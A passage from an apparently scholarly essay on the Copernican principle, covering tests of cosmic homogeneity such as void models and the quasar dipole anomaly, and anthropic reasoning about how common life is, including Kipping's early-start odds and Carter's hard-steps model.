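Astronomers could also test the theory by observing distant objects, whose light left them long ago. In a steady-state universe, distant regions should on average look like nearby ones. During the 1950s and 1960s radio astronomers counted far more faint, distant sources than the theory allowed. They also found that quasars, the extremely bright centres of certain galaxies, are much more common at great distances. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported a faint microwave glow from every direction, which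 most cosmologists recognised as radiation left over from a hot, dense early universe. Very few of them defended the theory after that.

### Keeping score

Predictions from ordinariness succeeded for stars, planets and galaxies. If the inhabited Moon, the inhabited planets, the inhabited Sun and the unchanging universe count as four failures, Laplace's rule gives the next such prediction a 4/9 chance of success. If the three claims about inhabitants of the solar system count as one failure, the chance is 4/7. Scoring Dick's table line by line could bring it close to zero.

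The kinds of prediction that succeeded are more informative than the number that did. Gravity collects gas into stars in the same way all over the Galaxy, and planets form from the material left around them. People who predicted more stars, planets and galaxies were predicting more products of processes that operate everywhere, even though they did not understand those processes. Herschel and Dick needed a much stronger assumption, that a solid globe with a day and a night would produce thinking beings, and they had only one example of that happening. Bondi, Gold and Hoyle assumed that a rule astronomers had checked only across space also held over time.

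One further prediction remains in dispute. *Fermi's Paradox* argues that if our planet is typical, far older civilisations should have had ample time to spread through the Galaxy, yet we see no trace of them. The paper concludes that the naive Copernican view must be wrong. But the prediction also depends on assumptions about how life develops and what civilisations do, and those could be wrong instead.

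### Discounting claims that flatter us

Sagan's explanation for the past demotions is a better argument than the length of his list. "We seem to crave privilege", he wrote, and we are not very critical of evidence that confirms what we would like to believe. On this view, the earlier claims failed for a common reason: people had accepted them partly out of vanity. If the same vanity lies behind a new claim, we should trust it less, however many earlier claims failed.

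Sagan asserts this bias and cites no studies of it. Psychologists have found that most people rate themselves above average at skills such as driving, but that is a comparison with other people and doesn't show that humans overrate their species. Resistance to evolution is more relevant, and Scientific American's *In Our Expanding Universe, Earth Is Nothing Special* (2009) gives creationism as an example of offended self-importance. But loyalty to scripture could produce the same resistance in someone with no vanity.

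Geocentrism, the standard example of vanity leading people into error, is a weak one, because people could have believed it for three thousand years without being vain. If Danielson is right, many of them thought the centre was the worst place in the universe. They also had respectable evidence for putting the Earth there. Sagan himself notes that the sky appears to turn around us and that astronomers did not detect the yearly shift in the positions of nearby stars until the 1830s.

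Some of Sagan's other evidence suggests the opposite. He reports that 75 per cent of Americans surveyed in 1954 were willing to say that the Sun is not alive, but only 30 per cent were in 1989. He takes this as a sign that we project our own nature onto everything. But people who do that tend to find minds all over the universe, as Herschel did, so they are unlikely to insist that we are alone in it.

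If the bias is real anyway, it weakens the evidence that popular belief provides for a flattering claim. Suppose your credence in such a claim is 0.5, and you learn that most people believe it. If people believe 80 per cent of flattering claims that are true and 20 per cent of those that are false, their agreement raises your credence to 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. If vanity leads them to believe half of the false ones, their agreement raises it only to 0.4 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.62. If they believe flattering claims equally often whether true or false, you learn nothing from their agreement and your credence stays at 0.5.

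The discount can cancel the support that a claim gets from being popular, but it can't make the claim improbable. It could do that only if people were more inclined to believe flattering claims when they are false than when they are true, and nobody has given a reason to think so. The discount also applies only to evidence that depends on human judgement, which excludes evidence such as the measured position of a star.

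Scientists may by now have the opposite bias. Livio writes in Edge that "Copernican humility" is a good scientific principle, and he finds the demotions uplifting because each was also a great discovery. Scientists can take pride in humanity's insignificance because they helped reveal it. Sagan was "amazed and disappointed" that anyone had ever taken seriously the theory that planets are rare. These examples don't measure the bias, and scientists who prefer the humble hypothesis may simply be learning from its successes in astronomy.

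The history of belief in life on the Sun shows that able people can be wrong for generations in a way that makes humans seem less special. Crowe thinks eminent astronomers were probably more willing to accept extraterrestrials in the 1770s than they are now. When Whewell attacked the idea of extraterrestrial life, the physicist David Brewster wrote a book in reply and populated the Sun with "the highest orders of intelligence". A reader in 1854 who gave less credence to whichever view flattered humanity more would have given less to Whewell's.

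## The Copernican principle in cosmology and how it is tested

Cosmologists use human ordinariness as one of two premises in a mathematical argument about the whole universe. The other is the observation that the cosmic microwave background, the glow that Penzias and Wilson reported in 1965, has almost the same temperature in every direction. The glow is about one part in a thousand warmer than average on one side of the sky and cooler by the same amount on the other, which most cosmologists attribute to the solar system's motion. Once they subtract that pattern, the remaining differences are about one part in 100,000.

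A sky that looks the same in every direction is isotropic, and a universe with the same density everywhere is homogeneous. Isotropy around one observer does not establish homogeneity, because someone at the centre of an onion would see the same thing in every direction even if each layer had a different density. *Inhomogeneous cosmologies, the Copernican principle and the cosmic microwave background* points out that we could similarly be at the centre of the universe and see a uniform microwave background that observers elsewhere do not see.

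The Copernican principle excludes that possibility. If observers everywhere see the same thing in all directions, then an observer halfway between any two places sees both at the same distance, one on each side, so they must have the same density. Since the two places could be anywhere, the density is the same everywhere.

### The Ehlers-Geren-Sachs theorem

That argument assumes that every observer sees matter spread evenly. In 1968 Jürgen Ehlers, P. Geren and Rainer Sachs proved a theorem that relies only on how observers see radiation. They showed that if an expanding universe contains pressureless matter and freely travelling radiation, and every observer moving with the matter sees exactly isotropic radiation, then the universe is exactly homogeneous and isotropic. *Does the Isotropy of the CMB Imply a Homogeneous Universe?* explains that cosmologists can therefore use the microwave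 background alone to infer how matter is distributed, provided they assume that other observers see it as we do.

Nobody sees an exactly isotropic background, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to us. In 1995 William Stoeger, Roy Maartens and George Ellis proved an approximate version, which *Cosmological models (Cargèse lectures 1998)* sets out. If the radiation is almost isotropic for all observers in some region, the region's geometry is almost that of a homogeneous and isotropic universe.

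*On the relation between the isotropy of the CMB and the geometry* (Räsänen, 2009) argues that even the approximate theorems do not apply to the real universe. The cosmic microwave background is nearly isotropic, but the matter around us is clumped into galaxies with almost empty space between them. In Räsänen's view, the observations show only that the universe is statistically uniform, meaning that large enough regions are alike on average.

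This statistical claim is the modern form of the cosmological principle, the idea that the universe is homogeneous and isotropic on large scales. It is stronger than the Copernican principle, which is only the idea that our location is not special. For example, if space were expanding faster along one axis than along the others, the cosmological principle would be false. But observers everywhere would see the same uneven expansion, so none would be in a privileged place.

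Astronomers can test homogeneity by counting the galaxies inside larger and larger spheres. In a homogeneous universe, doubling the radius multiplies the count by eight. Among nearby galaxies the figure is closer to four, but several teams have reported that it reaches eight for spheres more than about 300 million light years in radius. In *Colloquium*, a review of tests of the cosmological principle, Secrest, von Hausegger and colleagues (2025) object that some of these tests are circular. In the WiggleZ survey, for example, the largest spheres extended beyond the observed region, and the astronomers filled in the missing parts with simulated galaxies scattered at random.

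### Living near the centre of a void

In 1998 two teams reported that distant supernovae (exploding stars) were fainter than expected. The standard explanation is that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, driven by an unknown "dark energy" that makes up about 70 per cent of its contents. Some cosmologists instead proposed that we live near the centre of an enormous void. Space inside the void would expand faster than space outside because there would be less matter to slow it down.

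Light from far away left its source long ago, so when astronomers find slower expansion at great distances and faster expansion nearby, they normally conclude that the expansion has sped up over time. A void model explains the difference without acceleration, because in it the expansion rate varies from place to place.

Koberinski and colleagues note that void models can easily fit the supernova distances. But the voids have to be huge, with a diameter of almost 2 billion light years in some models and more than 9 billion in others. We would also have to be close to the centre, or the microwave background would look far more lopsided than it does. A 2010 analysis put us within about 260 million light years of the centre. If the void's radius is 5 billion light years, a random point inside it has a chance of (0.26 ÷ 5)³, or about one in 7,000, of being that central.

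That is an argument from typicality, and a defender of the void could reply that improbable things happen. Light scattered by distant gas is a better test, because it carries information about how the sky looks from the gas's location. Electrons in the hot gas of galaxy clusters scatter some of the microwave background towards us. If a cluster is moving relative to the background around it, the scattered light is slightly hotter or colder than the rest. This is called the kinetic Sunyaev-Zel'dovich effect. Its size is roughly the fraction of light scattered multiplied by the ratio of the cluster's speed to the speed of light.

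If a cluster scatters 1 per cent of the light passing through it and moves at 300 kilometres per second, an ordinary speed for a cluster, the temperature changes by 2.7 × 0.01 × 0.001 degrees, or 27 millionths of a degree. In a giant void, clusters far from the centre would move relative to the background at thousands of kilometres per second. At 3,000 kilometres per second, the change would be ten times as large, and it would have the same sign for clusters all over the sky.

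In 2008 Juan García-Bellido and Troels Haugbølle used measurements of only nine clusters to rule out deep voids larger than about 5 billion light years. Three years later Pengjie Zhang and Albert Stebbins considered scattering by free electrons everywhere, not just in clusters. They found that a void that imitated dark energy would produce much larger temperature fluctuations than measurements from Chile and the South Pole allowed. Their result assumed that matter and radiation started out in the same proportions everywhere. Other theorists tried to keep the void explanation by supposing that the Big Bang happened at different times in different places. In 2012 Philip Bull, Timothy Clifton and Pedro Ferreira found that the versions of these models that fit the supernovae and the microwave background predicted far too much scattering.

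A void would also distort the spectrum of the microwave background. Radiation at a single temperature has a blackbody spectrum. Electrons far from the void's centre would receive hotter radiation from one side of the sky than from the other and scatter some of both towards us, and the resulting mixture would not have a blackbody spectrum. Data from the COBE satellite limit the usual measure of this distortion to less than 15 parts in a million. Robert Caldwell and Stebbins showed in 2008 that this limit rules out the largest voids that could imitate acceleration, but not smaller ones.

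Chris Clarkson, Bruce Bassett and Teresa Lu devised a test that does not depend on any particular void model or theory of gravity. It uses redshift, the amount by which expansion has stretched the light from a distant object. In a homogeneous universe, the following formula gives the same value for the curvature of space at every redshift:

curvature = ((E × d′)² − 1) ÷ d².

Here E is the expansion rate at that redshift divided by today's rate, d is the distance multiplied by today's expansion rate and divided by the speed of light, and d′ is the rate at which d grows with redshift. In the standard model, d is about 0.44 at redshift 0.5 and 0.77 at redshift 1. Suppose astronomers measured E × d′ as 1.02 at both redshifts. The curvature would be 0.0404 ÷ 0.194, or 0.21, at redshift 0.5 and 0.0404 ÷ 0.595, or 0.07, at redshift 1. These values would be the same in a homogeneous universe, so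 the mismatch would be evidence against the Copernican principle.

But if the true value of E × d′ is exactly 1, an error of 2 per cent would produce the same false alarm. Applications of the test have so far found no significant variation in curvature, though their margins of error are wide. Combining several kinds of evidence gives tighter limits. In 2022 David Camarena and colleagues kept dark energy in the model and asked how large an additional void or lump could surround us. They found that on scales above about 300 million light years, its density could differ from the average by only about 1 per cent.

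Giant voids have therefore failed as a replacement for dark energy, though some cosmologists still doubt that the universe is uniform enough for the standard analysis. Pastén (2025), in *Cosmology without the cosmological principle*, modelled nearby matter as a fractal, with clumps inside larger clumps, and concluded that this could not fully account for the acceleration. Pastén also grouped supernovae by redshift and direction and got inconsistent values for the acceleration. Local motions may explain some of the inconsistency, since they distort the redshifts of the nearest supernovae.

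### The dipole anomaly

The strongest current challenge to the cosmological principle concerns the microwave background's dipole, a pattern with one high side and one low side. The background looks isotropic once astronomers subtract this dipole. If the dipole comes from our motion, the solar system is travelling at about 370 kilometres per second. In 1984 George Ellis and John Baldwin pointed out that the same motion should create a dipole in the number of distant galaxies.

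Two effects contribute. Motion shifts the apparent positions of sources towards the direction of travel, which packs more of them into each patch of sky ahead. It also makes those sources look brighter, so more of them pass the brightness limit of a survey. Together they give

dipole = (2 + x(1 + α)) × v ÷ c,

where v is our speed and c the speed of light. The number x describes how quickly the count rises as the brightness limit is lowered, and α describes how the sources' brightness changes with frequency. Bashir, Chingangbam and Appleby (2025), in *The CatWISE2020 Quasar dipole*, give 1.7 and 1.26 for a catalogue of 1.3 million quasars. The bracket comes to 5.84, and v ÷ c is 0.00123, so there should be about 0.7 per cent more quasars than average straight ahead and 0.7 per cent fewer behind.

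In 2021 Nathan Secrest and colleagues found a dipole more than twice that size in this catalogue, pointing roughly the same way as the microwave background's. They estimated the odds of getting such a result by chance at one in 2 million, or 4.9σ, where σ is the typical size of random scatter. Their 2025 review combines quasars with radio galaxies and reports a significance of about 6.4σ.

One radio galaxy can appear in a catalogue as several sources, which makes random fluctuations larger than a simple count suggests. Böhme, Schwarz and colleagues (2025) corrected for this in *Overdispersed radio source counts and excess radio dipole detection*. The correction widened the error margins by up to 60 per cent, but they still found a dipole 3.67 ± 0.49 times the expected size, a 5.4σ discrepancy. Only two of the six surveys they examined gave stable results on their own. Combining those two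 with a third gives the 5.4σ figure, and the two alone give 4.5σ.

Astronomers have examined the quasar result more closely. They have to discard more than half the sky, mainly because the Milky Way gets in the way, and on a partial sky more complicated patterns can look like a dipole. Quasars also cluster, so one side of the sky may really have more of them. Bashir and colleagues simulated both effects and found a significance of 3.63σ with no dipole from clustering, 3.44σ with one in a random direction, and 3.27σ with one aligned with our motion. By the convention that equates 4.9σ with a chance of one in 2 million, 3.27σ is a chance of about one in 1,900. In *Clustering properties of the CatWISE2020 quasar catalogue*, von Hausegger, Secrest and colleagues (2025) searched a slightly larger catalogue for the more complicated patterns and found none beyond noise, apart from a known trend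 caused by the way the satellite scanned the sky. They expect clustering to change the dipole by less than 5 per cent.

Oayda and Lewis (2026), in *Wising up to CatWISE*, simulated that trend. The satellite observed some regions less often, so its brightness measurements there are less accurate. Faint quasars outnumber bright ones, so errors push more quasars over the brightness limit than under it. After including this effect, they still found a dipole twice the expected size, now about 3σ away from the expected direction. But their simulation matched the data only when they more than doubled the published brightness errors. Either the published errors are too small or some other unidentified effect is distorting the counts, and both possibilities are reasons for caution about a signal of around 1 per cent.

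A faster solar system would not explain both the quasar and radio dipoles, because the first would require a speed of about 740 kilometres per second and the second about 1,360. Secrest and colleagues report that the quasars and radio sources agree better if the microwave dipole is entirely due to our motion and the excess in the other two dipoles has another cause, such as a concentration of matter far larger than standard cosmology allows.

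Other measurements of our motion favour the standard speed. *Modified Gravity and the Origin of the Excess Radio Galaxy Number-Count Dipole* (2026) cites a study of the kinetic Sunyaev-Zel'dovich effect that limits any part of the microwave dipole not caused by motion to a few tens of kilometres per second. *Testing the cosmological principle with quasars* (2026) reports no significant deviation from the principle. The Sunyaev-Zel'dovich limit makes it unlikely that distant matter and the background radiation move relative to each other, but it leaves open whether the excess in the counts is a real concentration of matter or a flaw in the catalogues. *Measuring peculiar velocity and tomographic redshift dipole with DESI DR1 catalogs* (2026) argues that telling such explanations apart requires measuring our speed without relying on counts, since small errors from uneven surveys can distort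 them.

If the excess is real, it is mainly evidence against the cosmological principle, because matter would be unevenly distributed on the largest scales. Observers elsewhere might see a similar imbalance, and nothing in the data suggests that we are at a special point. A giant void, by contrast, would have put us at a special point, its centre, from which the sky would still look isotropic.

### What could justify the principle

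Edward Milne, who introduced the cosmological principle in the 1930s, treated it as an axiom. The philosopher Karl Popper disliked "making of our lack of knowledge a principle of knowing something". In 1972 the physicist Steven Weinberg defended the principle more modestly. He wrote that cosmologists adopt it because it lets them make use of very limited data, and that if the data do not fit, they will have learned something important.

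Koberinski and colleagues accept that precise cosmology requires the Copernican principle, but they reject the argument that the principle is therefore true because precise cosmology is possible. Astronomers inside a giant void could make precise measurements and still mistake their surroundings for the whole universe. Koberinski and colleagues instead justify the principle by checks that could have failed, such as the tests of void models.

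Linford (2026), in *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe*, argues that some questions can't be settled by any such check. Light has had only a limited time to travel, so each observer sees only part of spacetime, which is all of space throughout its history. The philosopher David Malament conjectured in 1977, and J. B. Manchak proved in 2009, that almost every spacetime allowed by general relativity has a counterpart with a different overall structure that no observer in the original could distinguish from their own. Manchak constructed the counterpart by joining infinitely many copies of the original in a chain, with the joins outside the regions that observers can see, so that every possible view from the original also occurs somewhere in the counterpart.

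The obvious objection is that such a patchwork is absurdly artificial. Linford agrees, but replies that there are many other ways to build counterparts, and that even if each is improbable, they could collectively not be. That is correct, but it doesn't show that they are collectively probable.

Linford also denies that the Copernican principle can exclude the counterparts. The principle is plainly false if it means that every place has the same properties. If it means only that the laws of nature favour no place, it doesn't exclude the counterpart, which obeys the same laws as the original. The cosmological principle would exclude many counterparts, but assuming it would presuppose an answer to the question about overall structure. Many cosmologists now explain the uniformity we see by inflation, a burst of rapid expansion that enlarged one small region of the early universe. If they are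 right, space far beyond what we can see may be quite different.

The theorems do not prevent us from detecting a giant void inside the region we can see, because the void would change the light that reaches us. *On Under-determination in cosmology* (2014) describes a more general result from 2011. A single observer could in principle establish that the visible part of the universe is homogeneous, without first assuming that other observers see what we see, by watching the microwave background for long enough or by observing how distant matter scatters it.

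## Selection effects and the frequency of life elsewhere

The physicist Brandon Carter presented *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (1974) as a reaction against cosmologists' "exaggerated subservience" to the Copernican principle. He wrote that our situation need not be central but "is inevitably privileged to some extent", because observers can't exist just anywhere. Carter (1983) later explained that he wanted a position between "primitive anthropocentrism and its equally unjustifiable antithesis".

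One of Carter's examples was a coincidence between two huge numbers. The electrical attraction between a proton and an electron is about 10³⁹ times as strong as the gravitational attraction between them. The age of the universe divided by the time light takes to cross an atomic nucleus is about 10⁴⁰. The physicist Paul Dirac had suggested that gravity weakens as the universe ages, which would always keep the numbers close. Carter preferred an explanation that needs no new physics. The strength of gravity determines how long stars burn, and observers need stars, so anyone alive to compare the two numbers will find them close.

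Carter was pointing to a selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because people can observe only some of the situations that exist. The astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who studies sea life using a net with a two-inch mesh. Everything in the catch is more than two inches long, and the scientist concludes that the sea contains nothing smaller. But the catch would be the same if the sea were also full of smaller fish, because they would slip through the net.

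The weak anthropic principle is that we can only find ourselves where and when observers can exist. Carter also stated a strong version, quoted in Leslie's *Anthropic Prediction*, that the universe "must be such as to admit the creation of observers". Leslie takes this to mean simply that our universe permits observers, since we exist, a point that becomes important if there are many universes. Lacki describes more extreme versions, in which a universe without observers would be logically impossible. Arguments about how common life is need only the weak principle.

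### What our existence shows

Herschel and Dick reasoned that the Earth is an ordinary planet with life on it, so other planets probably have life too. This treats the Earth as a random sample of planets, but we could only have found ourselves on a planet with observers.

Suppose the universe has N suitable planets, and each has a probability p of producing observers. The probability that observers arise somewhere is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Lacki estimates that the observable universe has roughly 10²¹ rocky planets. With that figure for N, observers are practically certain to arise somewhere if p is one in a hundred, and also if p is 10⁻¹⁸, although the expected number of planets with observers is then only a thousand. The probability is 63 per cent if p is 10⁻²¹ and one in a thousand if p is 10⁻²⁴.

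Our existence is therefore good evidence against values of p far below 10⁻²¹, but it barely distinguishes between the values above that. If the universe extends well beyond what we can see, our existence rules out even less. Observers will find life on their own planet whatever the value of p. Brewer (2008) writes in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* that if only one planet had intelligent life, "we would find ourselves on it". People who hold the self-indication assumption disagree, and think our existence is strong evidence that observers are common. Under this assumption, one's existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply.

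When the evidence is this weak, the answer depends on the prior. Lacki discusses an argument by the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who points out that we don't know p even to the nearest power of ten. Suppose you give equal credence to each power of ten from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ up to 1. Only 21 of the 100 steps are above 10⁻²¹, so your credence that we are alone in the observable universe should be about 79 per cent. If you extend the range down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, it rises to 98 per cent. Lacki devised a prior that depends less on the lower limit and calculated an 18 per cent chance that the observable universe contains other intelligent beings. Under different assumptions, the figure ranged from 1.4 to 47 per cent.

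*Terrestrial Life in Light of the Copernican Principle* avoids part of the problem by assuming that life exists elsewhere and asking which kind is most common. In its example, life has arisen on 100 million worlds in our galaxy, and 80 million of them have the same form. A random inhabited world then has an 80 per cent chance of having that form, so ours probably does. But our world belongs to a narrower group, those with observers. If a form of life on 10 million of the worlds were ten times as likely as the others to produce observers, just over half of the worlds with observers would have that form.

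The Rare Earth argument reaches the opposite conclusion. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) traces the argument's best-known form to a book by Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee. On this view, planets like ours are so scarce, and animal-like life is so unlikely to evolve, that Earth may be the only planet in the Milky Way with such life.

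Supporters often cite unusual features of the Earth, such as its large moon. Suppose 1 per cent of rocky planets have a moon like ours. We were certain to see one if observers need it, but had only a one-in-a-hundred chance if it makes no difference. The Moon would then favour the hypothesis that observers need it by 100 to 1, but only if someone had picked out moons in advance. Any planet has hundreds of features, and a few will be that unusual by chance. To show that one of these makes life rare, biologists or geologists have to explain why life, or intelligent life, needs it.

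### Life's early start

Life appeared on Earth soon after the planet became habitable, and many scientists have taken this as a sign that life starts easily. In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, Spiegel and Turner (2011) examined how strong this evidence is. In their model, life has a constant chance λ per billion years of starting on a lifeless habitable planet. They also assume that evolution needs a long time to turn microbes into creatures who can wonder about their origins, so such creatures can exist only on planets where life began before some deadline.

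In Spiegel and Turner's optimistic case, life began within 0.2 billion years of the Earth becoming habitable, and had to begin within 3 billion years to leave time for us to evolve. If λ, the rate at which life starts, is very small, life probably started only once and was equally likely to start at any time before that deadline. The chance of a start in the first 0.2 billion years is 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.07. If λ is large, the chance is close to 1. Such an early start is therefore about 15 times as probable if life starts easily. In a more conservative case, life began within 0.8 billion years and the deadline was 0.9 billion. The ratio is then only 1.1, so life's early start is almost no evidence that life starts easily.

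People who accept a ratio of 15 can still disagree widely. Someone who starts with a 50 per cent credence that life starts easily ends at 94 per cent, while someone who starts at 0.1 per cent ends at 1.5 per cent. Spiegel and Turner made the same point with whole ranges of λ. If all rates from zero to 1,000 per billion years are equally likely at the start, 99.9 per cent of the credence is on rates above one per billion years, and the evidence hardly changes that. If all average waiting times up to 1,000 billion years are equally likely instead, almost all the credence starts on slow rates and stays there.

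They preferred a prior that gives each power of ten the same weight, from 0.001 to 1,000 per billion years. This prior puts half the credence on rates below one per billion years, and taking account of life's early start reduces that share to 12 per cent. Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis had earlier concluded from the early start that life cannot be extremely unlikely to arise. Spiegel and Turner found, as did Brewer, that this conclusion came mainly from Lineweaver and Davis's unstated prior.

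Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treated the pace of evolution as unknown too, and compared the hypothesis that life starts quickly with the hypothesis that it starts slowly. The resulting odds don't depend on anyone's prior for λ. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, updated the calculation with a new date for the last common ancestor of all known life, 4.2 billion years ago. ("Abiogenesis" is the origin of life from non-living matter.)

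Earth had oceans by 4.404 billion years ago, and plants may die out in about 0.9 billion years as the Sun brightens. The habitable window T is therefore 5.304 billion years, and life began within the first t = 0.204 billion years of it. Kipping assumes that intelligence typically takes far longer than T to evolve, because this is the least favourable case for the hypothesis that life starts quickly.

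If life starts quickly, it began almost at once, and the wait from then until intelligence was equally likely to have any length up to T. The actual wait was between 4.2 and 4.404 billion years. The probability of landing in that range is

t ÷ T = 0.204 ÷ 5.304 = 0.0385.

If life starts slowly, there were two long waits, one for life and one for intelligence, and every combination that adds up to less than T was equally likely. On a graph with one wait along each axis, these combinations fill a right-angled triangle of area T² ÷ 2, or 14.07. The combinations that fit our evidence have a first wait of less than 0.204 and a second between 4.2 and 4.404. They fill a small square of area t², or 0.0416. The probability is

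0.0416 ÷ 14.07 = 0.00296.

Dividing 0.0385 by 0.00296 gives odds of 13 to 1 that life starts quickly. In general the odds are T ÷ 2t. Fossils from 3.7 billion years ago make t equal to 0.7 and the odds 3.8 to 1, while disputed traces of carbon from 4.1 billion years ago give 8.7 to 1. Statisticians conventionally call evidence strong when the odds pass 10 to 1, and of these dates only the new one meets that standard. Its margin of error gives odds from about 10 to 18. Kipping also tried other dates for the end of the habitable window, and even supposed that a lost civilisation arose 535 million years ago, but the odds never fell below 10.

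Kipping cautions that the date for the common ancestor may prove wrong and that conditions like the early Earth's may be very rare. Spiegel and Turner add that if λ differs from planet to planet, observers will tend to live where it is high, so the Earth's rate may be well above average. However good the odds favoring a fast start are, they don't show how slow a slow start would be, because they count equally against a rate that would give our galaxy thousands of living planets and one that would give the observable universe only one.

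### Carter's hard steps

Kipping's 2020 analysis also found odds of about 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again if Earth's history were rerun. Carter argued for this view more confidently in 1983, and Mills and colleagues reconstruct his reasoning.

We appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, and the Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years. Carter assumed that the pace of evolution does not depend on the lifetime of the Sun. If intelligence usually evolves in much less than 10 billion years, we should have appeared much earlier. It would be an odd coincidence if it usually took about as long as the Sun lasts. If it usually takes far longer, most stars change before intelligence can evolve on their planets. On the few planets where it does evolve, a good part of the available time will probably have passed first. Carter chose the last option and concluded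 that intelligent life is very rare.

To explain the delay, he proposed that our evolution included one or more hard steps, necessary events that were unlikely to happen in the time available. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t grows roughly as tⁿ. On planets that complete them all, the last step happens on average n ÷ (n + 1) of the way through that time, which is halfway for one step, two-thirds for two and five-sixths for five.

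Carter first thought there had been one or two hard steps. But climate models now suggest that the Earth will become uninhabitable, at least for land plants, in 1 to 1.9 billion years, long before the Sun burns out. This puts us 71 to 82 per cent of the way through the Earth's habitable period, which fits two to five steps better. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter reconsidered the number and asked whether the origin of life was one of the steps. The number strongly affects the odds. If each of five steps takes 50 billion years on average, the chance of completing all five in 5 billion years is about one in 12 million.

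The number of hard steps also affects Kipping's odds, which treat everything between the first life and us as a single slow process. If that process instead took four hard steps, and the origin of life was also hard, then the origin was the first of five steps that all had to fit into the window, so an early date for it is less surprising. The same calculation then gives odds of T ÷ 5t, or only about 5.2 to 1, that life starts quickly.

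Researchers usually look for hard steps among events that seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues list five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and differ by no more than a factor of three. This is consistent with the model, in which hard steps should be roughly evenly spaced.

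Mills and colleagues then argue that an event can look unique without being improbable. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis about 100 million years ago, repeating a step that biologists long believed complex cells had taken only once. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have heard of them. Alternatively, the first lineage to succeed may have kept others from following. Early microbes could have eaten the ingredients for a second origin of life, and the oxygen that later microbes released would have destroyed the conditions for it.

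Mills and colleagues explain our late arrival by the history of oxygen. The atmosphere had almost none for the first half of the Earth's existence. People need at least 53 per cent of today's level to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of the planet's history. Carter had written that it was hard to think of a reason why our arrival would have been greatly delayed. Their explanation provides one, which reopens an option that Carter had ruled out in his argument by elimination.

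They don't claim to have refuted him. If the rise of oxygen was unlikely, it was also a hard step, though a geological one. Their model predicts that oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on older Earth-like planets, which astronomers may be able to check with future telescopes.

### Why we live in a spiral galaxy

The Milky Way is a disc with spiral arms. *Terrestrial planets across space and time* (2016) estimates that only about a quarter of rocky planets are in disc-dominated galaxies, and that about half are in elliptical galaxies, which are rounded and made up mostly of old stars. On those figures, our being in a disc galaxy is not very surprising. But in 2015 Pratika Dayal and colleagues calculated that a giant elliptical galaxy could have up to 10,000 times as many habitable planets as the Milky Way, after allowing for planets sterilised by exploding stars. In that case, a random habitable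 planet has at least a 90 per cent chance of being in an elliptical galaxy.

Whitmire (2020), in *The Habitability of Large Elliptical Galaxies*, compares us with all existing technological species and concludes that our location outside such a galaxy conflicts with the principle of mediocrity. One of two solutions Whitmire considers is that few habitable planets form in large elliptical galaxies. If those galaxies have no observers, we were certain to live somewhere else. If Dayal and colleagues are right and observers are spread in proportion to habitable planets, our chance of living somewhere else was at most 10 per cent. Our location therefore favours Whitmire's solution over this alternative by at least 10 to 1.

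The puzzle depends on which group we use for comparison. Disc galaxies like ours contain one in four rocky planets and perhaps one in ten habitable planets. Nobody knows what share of technological species they contain, so Whitmire has to assume that these species are distributed like habitable planets. If intelligence needs something that disc galaxies provide and elliptical galaxies lack, there is no puzzle, however many habitable planets elliptical galaxies have.

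It is also unclear how improbable a location has to be before it needs explaining. *SETI in 2020* (Wright 2021), a review of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, describes the Copernican principle as the expectation that life on Earth won't prove special "in too many or extreme ways". *Galactic Habitability Re-Examined* (2019) notes that about 7 per cent of well-studied nearby spirals resemble ours, and argues that this isn't small enough to worry about. Physicists who discuss apparent coincidences in the laws of nature deal with fractions of one in 100,000 or less.

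Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, say that the choice of comparison group matters much less than it seems. They propose a method called full indexical conditioning, in which a reasoner, Alice, treats everything she knows about herself as evidence, including all her memories. For each hypothesis, she multiplies the probability that someone with exactly those memories exists by the probability that a random choice among all observers would pick her.

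If there are M observers, and each has a tiny chance ε of being exactly like Alice, the first probability is about εM and the second is 1 ÷ M. Their product is ε however large M is, so Alice's existence doesn't favour a crowded universe over a nearly empty one. The statistician Radford Neal proposed a method that uses only the first probability. Brewer and colleagues object that, with a prior spread evenly over powers of ten, the method would make Alice 99.9 per cent sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets, merely because she exists.

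They use countries to illustrate comparison groups. Alice has spent her life in a cell and knows that she was born in Wales, but not how many people live there or in the United States. Her birthplace is evidence that the Welsh are a large share of the two populations combined. If she began by considering every share equally likely, her credence that Wales is the larger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Wales is in fact far smaller, but most people in the two countries would be right if they reasoned this way. Now suppose she compares herself with the whole world. The Welsh share of the world is the Welsh share of the two countries multiplied by the two countries' share of the world, so her evidence favours a large Welsh share of the two countries, just as before.

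This works only if the group is large enough to include everyone the question is about, and Brewer and colleagues leave a formal theory for later. It also doesn't settle Whitmire's puzzle, because the shares of rocky planets, habitable planets and observers are different quantities. With their method, though, we can tell which share our location bears on. Brewer and colleagues discuss why we orbit a star like the Sun when small red stars are far more numerous, and argue that the relevant share is that of individual observers. Sun-like stars may have more observers without having more civilisations. The same could be true of spiral galaxies.

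Brewer and colleagues apply the method to life's early start and get a simplified form of Kipping's result, multiplied by a weak factor that accounts for the fact that anyone exists at all. They conclude that life could still be extremely rare. Their derivation assumes that every planet with life has the same number of observers, which they admit may be unrealistic.

### Finding a second origin of life

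We could only have found ourselves on a planet with life, but we could have existed even if no nearby planet had any. Spiegel and Turner therefore argue that a single case of life with a separate origin would be much stronger evidence that life is not extremely rare than the early start of life on Earth is.

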